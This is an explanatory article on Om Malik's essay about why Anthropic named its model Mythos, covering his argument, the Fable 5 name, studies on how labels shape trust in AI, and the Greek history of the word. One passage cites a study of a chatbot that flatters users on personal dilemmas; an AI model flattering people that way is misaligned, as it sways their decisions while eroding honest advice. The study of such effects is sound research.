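# Om Malik's Essay on Why Anthropic Named Its Model Mythos

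## The essay, its author and the model it discusses

*The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* is an essay by Om Malik about the name of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Malik, a technology journalist turned investor, posted it on his personal website on 7 June 2026. The American AI company Anthropic had announced the model two months earlier and let only selected organisations use it. *Mythos* is a Greek word for speech, a story or a plot. Malik asked why a company that stands for safety and for telling the truth about AI would give its most powerful product such a name. He concluded that, by using the name, Anthropic asks the public to take its claims on trust.

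### Om Malik

Malik grew up in New Delhi, earned a chemistry degree there in 1986 and reached New York via London, looking for work as a journalist. He joined the launch team of Forbes.com in 1997. *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (Beschizza, 2026) recounts that he started Gigaom in late 2001 as a one-person blog, at first to promote *Broadbandits*, his book on financial misconduct in the telecoms industry during the dot-com bubble. The blog became a media company and research firm with 6.4 million monthly visitors at its peak, according to *Tech journalist Malik dies at 59* (Roush, 2026). Malik left Gigaom in 2014 to become a partner at True Ventures, a venture capital firm, and kept writing essays.

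Malik had long distrusted powerful people in his own industry. His New York Times obituary, excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Om Malik, Whose Blog Shaped How Silicon Valley Saw Itself* (2026), quotes his 2013 remark that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had "an air of amorality", years before that was a common complaint. By the spring of 2026 he was criticising Anthropic. In a reading-list newsletter sent shortly before he published *How AI Is Changing the Network(s)*, he wrote that the company was "slowly transforming into the boy who cried wolf". A later post on his website, om.co, began with an inquiry he had received about $10 million of Anthropic stock at a price that valued the company at $1 trillion. Malik thought that anyone who paid this before Anthropic filed its accounts with the US securities regulator was "buying the press release, not the financials". The Mythos essay's central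 complaint is that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for things, and he had already made that complaint about the company's finances.

Malik wrote these pieces while gravely ill. His friend John Gruber learned on 1 June that Malik had been in intensive care at Stanford since mid-April and needed a heart transplant. In *Om*, Gruber (2026) says that Malik had done his recent writing from a hospital bed. Malik died on 24 June 2026, aged 59. The essay on Mythos was his last, and the only later post on om.co is a short notice that he was taking a few days off. He did not live to see the filing he had been waiting for, which Fortune's reporters were working through in late October, according to the magazine's *Dario Amodei* page.

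### Anthropic, Claude and Mythos Preview

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write text and produce software. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the company was founded on the argument that developers who care about safety have to work at the frontier of the technology, and that by competing on safety they will lead their rivals to improve too, in a "race to the top". Working at the frontier is expensive. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion.

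Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, writes long public essays on where AI is heading, and Malik quotes two of them. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about AI's benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is a 20,000-word warning about AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

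Anthropic sells Claude in tiers that differ in size and price. For some years it had three, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, each larger and more expensive than the last. Molyneux explains in *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that Mythos was a new tier above them. According to a price list in The Decoder, the Mythos-class models that Anthropic released in June 2026 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Tokens are the fragments of text that such models read and write.

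An accidental data leak in March revealed that Mythos Preview existed, and Fortune (2026) was the first to report it. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April and published a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Mythos Preview "our most capable frontier model to date". The company held it back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, and instead offered it to chosen partners through Project Glasswing.

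Malik posted his essay on 7 June and wrote in it that only the trusted could see the model. That changed in part on 9 June, when Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale under the name Fable 5, as Fortune reported, and kept a version called Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

### Malik's argument

The essay opens with the mismatch between Anthropic and the name Mythos. Malik writes that Anthropic justifies its existence by saying someone needs to tell the truth about what the industry is building. He says the company then chose a word that, in its oldest sense, means a story people receive rather than verify.

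Malik explains the word *mythos* by contrasting it with *logos*, Greek for word, account or reasoning. A mythos told people how things are by narrating how they came to be, such as where fire came from, how the gods were born or who founded the city. Logos was argument from evidence. For Malik, logos tells people how a thing works and mythos tells them why it matters, and he thinks he has spent his career mixing the two. His argument depends on a difference in how people come to hold a claim. Anyone may question a logos claim and ask to see the evidence, but nobody checks a mythos, because the community that holds it says it is true and the story makes sense of things that people want explained.

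Malik writes that by naming the model Mythos, Anthropic is "encoding an instruction" to the public to think about the model receptively, and not to ask for the safety evaluation, the benchmark scores or the table of who owns the company's shares. He treats Amodei as the person who named the model. As a sign that Amodei thinks in this register, Malik quotes *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei describes humanity entering a "rite of passage" that is both turbulent and inevitable. Malik says scientists and engineers do not talk like that.

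The historical examples come next. In each of them somebody gains power from a story that nobody is in a position to cross-examine:

- Augustus, the first Roman emperor, let the eastern provinces worship him while he kept up a show of reluctance in Rome. He commissioned the *Aeneid*, Virgil's epic tracing Rome to a divine plan, and had it published although the dying poet wanted it burned. Amodei, Malik says, "is making the same calculation".
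- Medieval kings claimed to rule by divine right, and no evidence could count against such a claim. When Parliament executed Charles I of England, the radical part for Malik was less the killing than the idea that law and evidence had authority over the king's story.
- John O'Sullivan coined "Manifest Destiny" in 1845 for the expansion of the United States across the continent. *Manifest* means obvious, so the phrase settles the question before anyone can raise it. Within a decade, Malik says, its users no longer experienced it as a story at all.
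- Silicon Valley has its garages and college dropouts, and a tale of liberation that made getting rich feel like healing the world. Malik adds a view he attributes to the investor Peter Thiel: a start-up depends on a founding myth, because its claims about the future come true only if enough people believe them early.

Malik then lists Anthropic's actions in order. It raised billions from Google and Amazon at valuations that only make sense if the technology is among the most consequential ever made. Its chief executive predicted both catastrophe and salvation, and Malik calls both predictions unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. The company named the model, then said the public could not have it, citing cybersecurity. Malik calls this "controlled revelation", in which a speaker who never lies can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell and in what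 order. He finds the same trick in the name of Project Glasswing, which refers to a butterfly with transparent wings even though the project is closed to outsiders.

Malik next criticises Anthropic's candour about danger. Most companies play down the harm their products might do, while Anthropic says that its own might be catastrophic. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, and that no one had elected him. Malik points out that Amodei kept the power anyway. He argues that a company that makes such admissions looks like the one honest party, so people stop asking it for outside verification. The company loses little by making them, and the trust it gains can lead people to accept claims that are hard to check, such as those about its valuation, the model's abilities and its progress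 on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend).

A story of this sort also needs witnesses, since nobody can anoint himself, and Malik thinks Amodei's dealings with the White House and the Vatican provide them. Government makes policy in agencies and staff meetings, so he believes the point of meeting the President is the photograph. In his reading, Pope Leo, a defender of the poor with no special liking for technology, serves as a character witness for Anthropic's moral seriousness. Malik compares their roles to those of the Senate and the priests under Augustus.

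Near the end, Malik turns to Plato and Nietzsche. Plato would have recognised the sophist, who produces belief by selecting and arranging and spares the audience the work of reasoning. Nietzsche, who argued that people without power invent moral values to use against those who have it, would have looked for an underlying rivalry. Anthropic lacks the reach of Google or Microsoft and the fame of OpenAI, so it promotes a morality in which the careful company is the better one, which Malik calls a competitive weapon.

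Malik closes by listing what every large use of mythos has in common. Evidence is missing or unwelcome, the name already contains the answer, and believers are inside while sceptics are outside. "That is not a security policy," he writes. "That is a priesthood." He considers the model's name an admission to those who know how to read it.

### Three claims in one

Malik presents all this as one argument, but it contains three claims, any of which could be true while the other two are false.

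One claim is that Anthropic chose the name to discourage questions. Malik commits himself to this when he writes of an instruction, and again when he says that Amodei does not want a more transparent accounting because it would not serve "the trillion-dollar story". The word *admission* also seems to imply intent, though his qualification about knowing how to read the name leaves some room for Anthropic to have given itself away without meaning to. Settling the matter would require knowing how people at Anthropic arrived at the name, and the company did publish a footnote about that.

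Another claim is that hearing the name makes people less inclined to ask for evidence. Most of the history in the essay bears on this claim because it concerns audiences, such as the Americans who took Manifest Destiny for plain fact. A name's effect can easily differ from what the company intended. A company might pick a name because it sounds grand and still lull the public, or pick one to lull the public and find that everybody asks for the benchmarks anyway. Evidence for this claim would have to come from how journalists, customers and officials behaved after April 2026.

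Malik's last complaint is that outsiders cannot test what Anthropic says about its model. The name doesn't affect this complaint, which would be just as strong if Anthropic had called the model Opus 5 and restricted it in the same way. Publishing everything about the model would have removed the complaint, even with the name Mythos. Malik also makes a stronger version of the claim without marking the change. He writes that the proof "does not exist in a form that would survive scrutiny", which is a prediction that Anthropic's claims would have failed if someone had checked them.

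Much of the essay's force comes from how its claims about the model's name and restricted access reinforce each other. The restricted access makes the name look sinister, which in turn makes the restriction look like concealment.

### Reception

The essay drew praise and little argument. The software developer Manton Reece linked to it on 8 June as "a great blog post" and quoted the lines on Project Glasswing without saying whether he thought they were right. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress and Malik's best friend, called it "beautiful and prescient" in a post now in ma.tt's *Monthly Archives* (2026). He thought it had predicted some of "this Fable kerfuffle", but didn't say which part of Fable 5's troubled first weeks he meant. Beschizza quoted the priesthood passage in his obituary of Malik. This praise came mostly from friends and mourners, so it is better evidence of affection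 for Malik than of agreement with his reasoning.

The essay drew little attention elsewhere. On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* was submitted to Hacker News, a discussion site where programmers might have challenged it, but received one point and no comments. There seems to be no extended published reply. Malik's death seventeen days after publication may partly explain this, as may the launch of Fable 5, which gave people who follow Anthropic something newer to discuss.

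The closest thing to a debate is in the comments below Malik's essay, though most are compliments and the later ones are condolences. One admirer wrote that the claim that a model is too powerful to release is "impossible to check". Another reader recalled that Anthropic had objected to the Pentagon's proposed use of its models in fully automated weapons, and asked whether that public stand on principle was also part of the myth-making. Only one commenter disputed Malik's reading of the name, saying that Anthropic probably just saw Mythos as "the next size up" after Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

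## What Anthropic said about the name, and simpler explanations

### The footnote

Anthropic explained the name in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the model on 7 April. Malik's essay leaves this explanation out. The company derives *Mythos* from the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" and describes it as "the system of stories through which civilizations made sense of the world".

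Part of Anthropic's explanation supports Malik. It went beyond "utterance", a plain meaning of the Greek word that would suit a program that produces text, to the stories of whole civilisations. So Malik was not forcing a grand meaning onto a word that the company had picked only for its sound. He wrote that a mythos "provides a framework that holds the world together", which is close to the company's explanation.

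Malik's argument depends most on the step from stories that make sense of the world to stories that nobody checks, and the footnote doesn't support that step. In it, Anthropic explains what the stories did for people but doesn't mention evidence or trust. Malik is arguing about whether people questioned the stories, and a person can use a story to make sense of the world while doubting parts of it.

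Anthropic's footnote on the name Mythos gives a derivation and a meaning but doesn't explain how they relate to the model. A neighbouring footnote, on the butterfly behind the name Glasswing, gives two ways the metaphor fits the project. One guess is that Mythos, a word for a civilisation's whole stock of stories, suits a language model because it learns from an enormous store of human writing. The naming agency River and Wolf offers a different explanation in *Glasswing and Mythos*, an admiring commentary. It takes the name to suggest "how facts are organized into understanding", and considers that apt for a model that has to work out how a software flaw behaves after finding it. This is trade opinion, not evidence of what Anthropic meant. Still, the agency started from the same Greek word as Malik and took it to invite analysis, which is nearly the opposite of his interpretation.

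Malik might have answered that the footnote is the admission he was talking about, printed small for those who know how to read it. But then no footnote could count against his reading, because he would treat a missing explanation as concealment and an explanation as a confession. He criticizes Amodei's predictions for the same flaw.

### The next size up

The simplest alternative to Malik's account came from the reader who thought Mythos was just the next size after Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. That pattern dates from March 2024, when Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* introduced the three models. Amodei explained the names that November, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. "We ended up with this kind of poetry theme," he said. He described a haiku as a really short poem and a sonnet as a medium-sized one, and he connected *Opus* with *magnum opus*, a large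 work.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, listed the launch prices per million input tokens as 25 cents for Haiku, $3 for Sonnet and $15 for Opus, which made Opus five times the price of Sonnet. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.8, so by price Mythos looks like one more tier above Opus.

Anthropic also used the name as a label for a class from the beginning. Its April announcement said it hoped to offer "Mythos-class models" widely one day, a phrase that fits a tier better than a one-off title. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defined the class as a tier above Opus "in capability".

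The link between tier names and model size is looser than the commenter may have supposed. IBM's *What is Claude AI?*, an explainer from early 2026, notes that Anthropic had not published how the names correspond to the models' actual sizes. The names also don't reliably rank capability across generations. Amodei said in the same interview that Sonnet 3.5 was smarter than the original Opus 3. A tier name mostly indicates a model's price and power relative to others of its generation.

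The tier explanation accounts well for why Anthropic needed a new name. In the system card, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, and Opus was the top tier. Calling the new model Opus 5 would have suggested a routine update at a similar price.

This explanation accounts less well for the choice of *Mythos* in particular. A mythos is not a poem and has no typical length. *Epic* would have continued the poetry theme, and *Saga* would have come close. The footnote helps a little, because a system of stories is bigger than any single work and so can follow Opus in order of size. But wanting a big literary word only narrows the candidates, and Malik asked why Anthropic chose this one. His reading and the commenter's are compatible, because Anthropic could have needed a name for a larger tier and picked the suitable word with the most solemn associations.

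### The name Fable

Two days after Malik posted his essay, Anthropic used another literary name, Fable 5, which tests both accounts. A fable is a short tale, usually with a moral, so if Anthropic's names tracked the length of literary forms, Fable 5 should have been a small, cheap model. But Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their joint system card as "two configurations" of one new model and charges the same for both, so the difference between the names has nothing to do with size. The two differ in their safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain subjects, such as hacking or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, also treats the two as identical apart from what Fable 5 will not do.

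Anthropic explained this name in a footnote too, writing that *Fable* comes from the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", and is "akin to the Greek *mythos*". It added that the two models have different names because they have different safeguards. It had given no such reason in April. The company wanted a second name for a version with more restrictions, and it picked a word that means nearly the same as the first.

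Some of this supports Malik's reading. Anthropic chose another name from storytelling when its ladder of model sizes gave it no reason to, so the theme is more than a by-product of that ladder. From 9 June, the names also marked who was trusted, since vetted partners got Mythos and everyone else got Fable. Malik had written that a mythos requires an inside and an outside, and the names now made that division, though Anthropic said so openly.

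The name Fable is awkward for Malik's argument. In everyday English a fable is an invented tale, and sometimes a plain falsehood. A company that chose names to make the public accept its claims without question would hardly have put that word on the version the public can buy. Malik had written that a mythos was "Not a lie. Not a fable," but Anthropic was now presenting the two ideas as closely related. It seems most likely that people at Anthropic chose Fable because they enjoy literary words and their origins, and did not worry much about how this one would sound to a sceptic. If so, they may well have chosen Mythos in the same spirit a few months earlier.

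### Who chose the name

Malik calls Amodei "the man who named the model" and gives no source. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that Anthropic or "they" named it. Nobody at the company appears to have said publicly who proposed the word or what the alternatives were, and the footnotes are unsigned. When Amodei discussed the older names in 2024, he spoke of what "we" had ended up with, which sounds more like a group decision than his own. IBM's explainer, which predates Mythos, notes that Anthropic "has never explained its model naming process".

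As chief executive, Amodei presumably approved the name and can fairly be held responsible for it. But Malik also uses Amodei's essays as evidence of why Anthropic chose it, and they are much weaker evidence if an engineer or someone in marketing came up with the name.

Amodei's own remarks about naming don't sound like a careful strategist's. He told Fridman that "no one's figured out naming", and that Anthropic found it surprisingly hard, given how trivial it is compared with the science of training models. He also agreed that the company should have found a better name for an updated Sonnet 3.5, which it had released under the old name. But he was talking mostly about version numbers, more than a year before Mythos, so his remarks are weak evidence about a flagship's name.

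Knowing when Anthropic chose the name would be more informative. Malik places the name just before the restriction. According to the system card, staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company decided on the restriction after testing the model's hacking skills. The leak in March shows that the name existed by then. If Anthropic chose the name before seeing those test results, it cannot have chosen it to suit a restriction it had not yet decided on. No public information establishes whether the name or the test results came first.

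### Whether a name changes how people judge a system

The name could have affected the people who heard it, whatever Anthropic intended. Computer scientists have worried about this sort of effect for half a century. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code does. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web page that reproduces the passage as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later quoted it, gives his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. A researcher who chooses that name assumes that the program understands something, which still has to be shown. McDermott thought this researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher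 could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

The same substitution works on Anthropic's announcement. If G0034 replaces Mythos throughout, the main claims keep their meaning. For example, the claim that G0034 found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system is still either true or false. *Mythos* is not a wishful mnemonic in McDermott's sense, because it doesn't name an ability the model might lack. At most it sets a tone. McDermott's point about self-deception still matters for Malik's argument, because it means a name can mislead people even if nobody planned it.

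More recent work also deals mainly with words for mental abilities. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) examines terms such as "thinking" and "reasoning", and argues that AI researchers keep the psychological force of these words while hedging what they would normally imply. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes a related case about "chain of thought", the usual term for the steps a model writes out on its way to an answer, and concludes that borrowing words this way is "useful, but never neutral". The idea of strategic polysemy, or profiting from a word's several meanings, fits Mythos quite well, and it is a milder charge than Malik's and easier to defend. The name has the grandeur of a founding myth, and if anyone objects, Anthropic can point to a footnote in which it means "narrative".

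*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on how the terms used for automated decision systems affect people's views of them. In the first, 397 participants, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system, and rated it on six properties. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36% for tangibility, 18% for competence, 14% each for controllability and resemblance to a human, and 11% for complexity. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm" and more complex than an "automated system".

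The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these ratings. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with another term moved the average rating by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while changing the task could move it by more than 1.7. Langer and colleagues suspect that the explicit comparison with humans reduced the differences between terms. If the result holds up, a term can make a system sound more capable in general without changing how people rate it on specific tasks.

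In the second experiment, 622 people read a scenario about a worker called Chris. In one version a system assigned him a machine part to check in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his phone calls with customers. The researchers gave the system one of six names or replaced it with a human manager. Overall, participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they rated the algorithm and the statistical model as fairer. The researchers found no effect of the term on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for evaluating calls but the worst for assigning maintenance work.

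The term "artificial intelligence" suggested more competence than "algorithm" in the first experiment but earned less trust in the second. A name as grand as Mythos might likewise make people wary, as it did Malik, who began asking questions when he heard it.

Participants in these experiments had little information besides the term, and Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on it most when they know little else. Most people were in a somewhat similar position in April 2026 because they could not try Mythos Preview. However, they could read news about it, while participants had no comparable source of information.

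Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find small effects. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) describes a design that separates the effect of a label from the quality of the thing labelled. Participants read health information by a human or a language model, under a label that was sometimes true and sometimes false, and rated how much they trusted it:

| Actual source | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
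|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.13 points on average, and by about the same amount for both sources. The actual source had a larger effect, as people trusted the language model's text 0.23 points more.

Even a direct warning has little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI changed none of their measured perceptions. Explicit warnings about the flattery or its effects lowered their trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce the chatbot's influence on them. So measuring only how people feel about a system can miss how much it sways them.

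Impressions don't always spread from one quality to another. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. Three functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but no other main effect survived statistical correction.

All of these experiments used descriptive terms, labels or displayed functions, which give people some information about a system. A brand name like Mythos gives them almost none, so there is little reason to expect it to have a larger effect.

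### An experiment on the name

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the name Mythos itself. A good experiment would give participants the same announcement of a new model and change only the model's name, to Mythos, Epic, G0034 or a plain version number. The announcement could come from an invented company, since many people already have opinions about Anthropic. Epic would help separate the effect of sounding large and literary from that of suggesting a received story, and G0034 would be McDermott's neutral baseline.

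Asking how much people trust the model would miss Malik's point. He thinks that the name stops people asking for evidence, which is more than being impressed by it. The experiment would therefore have to vary the evidence too, so that half the participants read claims backed by outside tests and the other half read the same claims on the company's word alone. If *B* is the average belief in the claims, the quantity to measure is:

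[*B*(Mythos, tested) − *B*(Mythos, untested)] − [*B*(plain name, tested) − *B*(plain name, untested)]

Malik's theory predicts a negative number. Suppose that under the plain name, belief is 70 out of 100 with outside tests and 50 without them. A name that only impresses people might raise those figures to 75 and 55. The gap would still be 20, so the result would be zero. A name that works as Malik describes might raise them to 75 and 70. The gap would shrink to 5, for a result of −15, because outside tests would hardly affect readers' belief any more. The researchers could also offer links to the safety evaluation and the benchmark scores, two of the things Malik says the name discourages people from asking for, and count how many participants open them.

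The study would also need to vary whether access is restricted, because the public learned of the name and the restriction at almost the same time and could have been reacting to either. Only some participants should see Anthropic's explanation of the Greek word, because many English speakers may have only a vague idea of what a mythos is, and the name can hardly influence people who miss its meaning.

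Such a study would have to be large. If the name shifts ratings by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the warning labels' weaker effects, a comparison of two names needs about 1,600 people per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Detecting a difference of that size between two gaps takes about twice as many people per group. Langer and colleagues' second experiment had around 44 per group.

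## What mythos meant in Greek

As part of his case, Malik writes that *mythos*, "in the oldest sense of the word", meant a story that people receive and do not verify. In the oldest surviving Greek poems, however, a mythos is usually a forceful speech by someone who claims authority, and listeners of equal rank can argue with it. The sense Malik describes appears about three centuries later, mostly in writers who complained about stories nobody could check.

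### Commands and boasts in Homer

In *Performance, Speech-Act, and Utterance*, the opening chapter of *The Language of Heroes* (1989), the classicist Richard Martin distinguishes two words for speech in Homer's *Iliad*, *mythos* and *epos*, which dictionaries had treated as near-synonyms. He argues that an *epos* is an utterance, ideally a short one, as the listener hears it, while a *mythos* is "a speech-act indicating authority", performed at length and usually in public. A speech-act is something a person does by speaking, such as giving an order. Martin counts 167 uses of *mythos* and its related verb in the poem, and classes all but 12 as proposals, commands, threats or boasts.

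In an early example, the Greek commander Agamemnon orders the priest Chryses out of the camp. The old man is afraid and, in Martin's translation, "obeyed the muthos". He gives in without argument, much as Malik says people accept a mythos, but he is accepting an order, which is neither true nor false, so he has nothing to verify.

Other characters do not accept every mythos they hear. When the Trojan elder Antenor proposes giving Helen back to the Greeks, Paris tells him he could have thought of a better mythos. The young warrior Diomedes spends much of the poem learning to make a mythos that will survive objections, and in Book 14 he answers in advance anyone who might dismiss his mythos because of his youth or ancestry.

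Whether a listener could object depended on rank. When the Greek troops run for their ships in Book 2, Odysseus holds back the kings with gentle *epea*, the plural of *epos*. He drives back the common soldiers with a sceptre and a mythos, telling them to sit still and listen to stronger men. This scene is the best support in Homer for Malik, because ordinary people have to accept what they hear on account of who is speaking.

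The classicist Robert Fowler mentions in *Thoughts on Myth and Religion in Early Greek Historiography* (2009) that Irene de Jong made important qualifications to Martin's thesis, though he considers the general tendency clear. Mythos could also mean a tale in early Greek. According to thetimes.gr's *Anthropic Names New AI Model 'Mythos' After Greek Word* (2026), calling a tale a mythos did not imply that it was true or false. So Malik is right that "word" and "story" are old meanings, but neither included a refusal to verify.

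### Hesiod and the speech of the powerful

Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions, goes further than Martin in his book *Theorizing Myth* (1999). According to a 2000 review in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Lincoln argues that in Hesiod mythos is true, manly speech and logos is feminine falsehood. A reader's review on lit.salon, *Myth as Narrative and Ideology*, adds that Lincoln finds early logos almost entirely among women and the physically weak.

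Pandora, the first woman, is an example. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, from around 700 BC, Zeus has the gods make her as a punishment for men, and Hermes puts falsehoods and "seductive words" (*logoi*, the plural of *logos*) into her. Lincoln points out in *Poetic, Royal, and Female Discourse* that Zeus had ordered a nobler kind of speech for her, which epic poets mostly reserve for exchanges between gods and humans. She got an inferior voice instead, and Hermes added the lies without Zeus's authorisation.

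Hesiod doesn't keep to this division. Zeus is powerful, yet he tricks his first wife Metis with the same "seductive" logoi. Hesiod introduces his tale of the golden, silver and later races of humanity as a logos, though it is plainly a myth. He also predicts that in a wicked age bad men will harm better ones with crooked mythoi. In the *Theogony*, his poem on the birth of the gods, he calls the Muses' first words to him a mythos, and in them they boast that they can tell lifelike lies as well as the truth.

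Even so, Pandora's story is a problem for Malik's pairing, because in this case the logoi are what men should have distrusted.

Lincoln's wider argument is more helpful to Malik. He defines myth as "ideology in narrative form", meaning a story that ranks people and makes the ranking look natural. According to the publisher's summary of Lincoln's *Theorizing Myth*, Athenian democracy and the growing use of writing set off struggles over authority, and mythos gave way to logos because of these struggles, not because of a sudden "Greek miracle" of reason.

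A more accurate etymology might therefore have served Malik better. He could have written that Anthropic named its model after the speech of men whom others had to obey. But Agamemnon's order had force because he commanded an army, whatever the order was called, and a company can't gain that kind of authority by choosing a word.

Lincoln admits that scholarship is also ideology in narrative form, but he says it differs in having footnotes, which let other people check the work. Anthropic's claims could also be judged by whether other people can check them.

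### How the word lost its authority

Around 500 BC, Hecataeus of Miletus opened his *Genealogies* with "Thus speaks Hecataeus", using the verb related to *mythos* to try to gain authority. He then said he was writing what he thought true, because the *logoi* of the Greeks were many and ridiculous. Fowler observes that this is the exact opposite of the later usage, since here the *mythos* is the reliable account and the *logoi* are the silly ones. Hecataeus was taking over the role of the Muses, who had traditionally guaranteed that a poet's story was true.

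His rivals all made the same claim for themselves and scorned his. Fowler thinks the word got its bad name once writers routinely challenged each other's authority and began to use *mythos* for a rival's pretentious or ridiculous assertion. The historian Herodotus used the noun only twice, both times with contempt and probably about Hecataeus. In one passage he complains that a man who explained things by the river Ocean had carried his mythos into the realm of the invisible, where nobody could refute it. Some 2,400 years later, Malik makes nearly the same complaint about Anthropic.

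The change took time. The poet Pindar used *mythos* for the deceptive tales of other poets and for his own work. Fowler sums up the attitude as "my mythos is true, but your mythos is false". He defines the word in the age of Herodotus as "a contestable story about the past and/or about gods", which is almost the reverse of Malik's definition.

Thucydides, who wrote his history of the war between Athens and Sparta late in the fifth century BC, came closer to Malik. He complained that people accept reports about the past without testing them, even reports about their own city. Most Athenians, for example, believed that Hipparchus was tyrant when two assassins killed him in 514 BC, but Thucydides says that his elder brother Hippias ruled. He accused earlier prose writers of trying to please their listeners with material that nobody could test, much of which had become *mythōdes*, or story-like,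 over time. He accepted that leaving out the story-like might make his own history less enjoyable to hear.

So the idea of a story that people accept without testing it is Greek, and Malik was right to see it as a danger. But the Greeks who connected this idea with mythos were critics who used the word to warn readers. A reader of Thucydides who came across something called Mythos would have had a reason to ask for the evidence. The *Bryn Mawr* reviewer objects that Lincoln leaves out Herodotus and Thucydides, whose usage weakens his claim that mythos kept its power into the fourth century.

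### Plato on stories that nobody can check

Malik's definition is closest to the one that Luc Brisson, a French scholar of ancient philosophy, finds in the fourth-century BC philosopher Plato. In *Scientific Knowledge and Myth* (2004), Brisson says that Plato contrasts mythos and logos by their form and by whether they can be verified. A mythos narrates events one after another, while a logos is an argument whose steps lead necessarily to a conclusion. Plato counts a discourse as verifiable only if the senses or the intellect can reach what it describes. Myths describe gods, demons and the fate of the soul after death, which neither can reach. Brisson thinks this is why Plato sometimes treats myth as false and sometimes as true.

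Malik also makes verification the dividing line, but in Brisson's account a myth's subject matter makes it impossible for anyone to check. Most of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were verifiable in Brisson's terms, even though most outsiders lacked the means to verify them in April 2026. Programmers can establish whether software contains a flaw by examining it, and Anthropic's partners could try the model themselves. Amodei's predictions of catastrophe and salvation fit Plato's category better, since nobody can observe the future, although some may eventually prove true or false.

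Scholars disagree about how much of this was new. According to the publisher's summary of Brisson's *Plato the Myth Maker*, Plato was the first to use the word for a fictional story. Martin, however, cites Marcel Detienne's finding that *mythos* could mean a tale or a lie as early as Hesiodic poetry. Fowler thinks Plato was refining a simpler contrast between mythos and logos that the sophists, paid teachers of argument and public speaking, had already drawn. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras asks his audience whether they would like a mythos or a logos, and chooses the mythos because it will be more pleasant.

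Plato did not apply the labels strictly either. In the *Gorgias*, his teacher Socrates predicts that his listener will consider a story about the judgement of the dead a mythos, but says he considers it a logos because he is going to tell it as the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Myths* gives further examples, including one story that Plato calls a mythos in one dialogue and a *phēmē* (an oracle, tradition or rumour) in another.

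### Plato's censorship and his own myths

Malik writes that Plato thought myth useful for educating the young but dangerous when adults get it in place of rigorous argument. The part about the young fits the *Republic*, Plato's dialogue about an ideal city, where Socrates says that children hear stories before anything else. He calls these stories generally false but adds, as Fowler notes in *What's in a Myth?* (2017), that "there is some truth in them". He wants the city's founders to supervise the storytellers, and mothers and nurses to tell only stories the founders approve.

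Socrates would censor Homer and Hesiod mainly because their gods lie, fight and commit crimes, not because the poets lack evidence. He believes that real gods must be good and that people copy what they admire. In one of Hesiod's tales, the god Cronus castrates his father, and Socrates says the young should not hear it even if it is true. If it has to be told, he would allow only a very few people to hear it, sworn to secrecy, after sacrificing an animal so large and rare that hardly anyone could get one.

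Malik's claim about adults fits the *Republic* less well. In Book 3, Socrates proposes a myth for the whole city, which tells the citizens that the earth gave birth to them and that each of them has gold, silver, bronze or iron in their nature, which determines their place in society. He hopes to persuade the rulers first, then the soldiers and then everyone else. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks later ones might.

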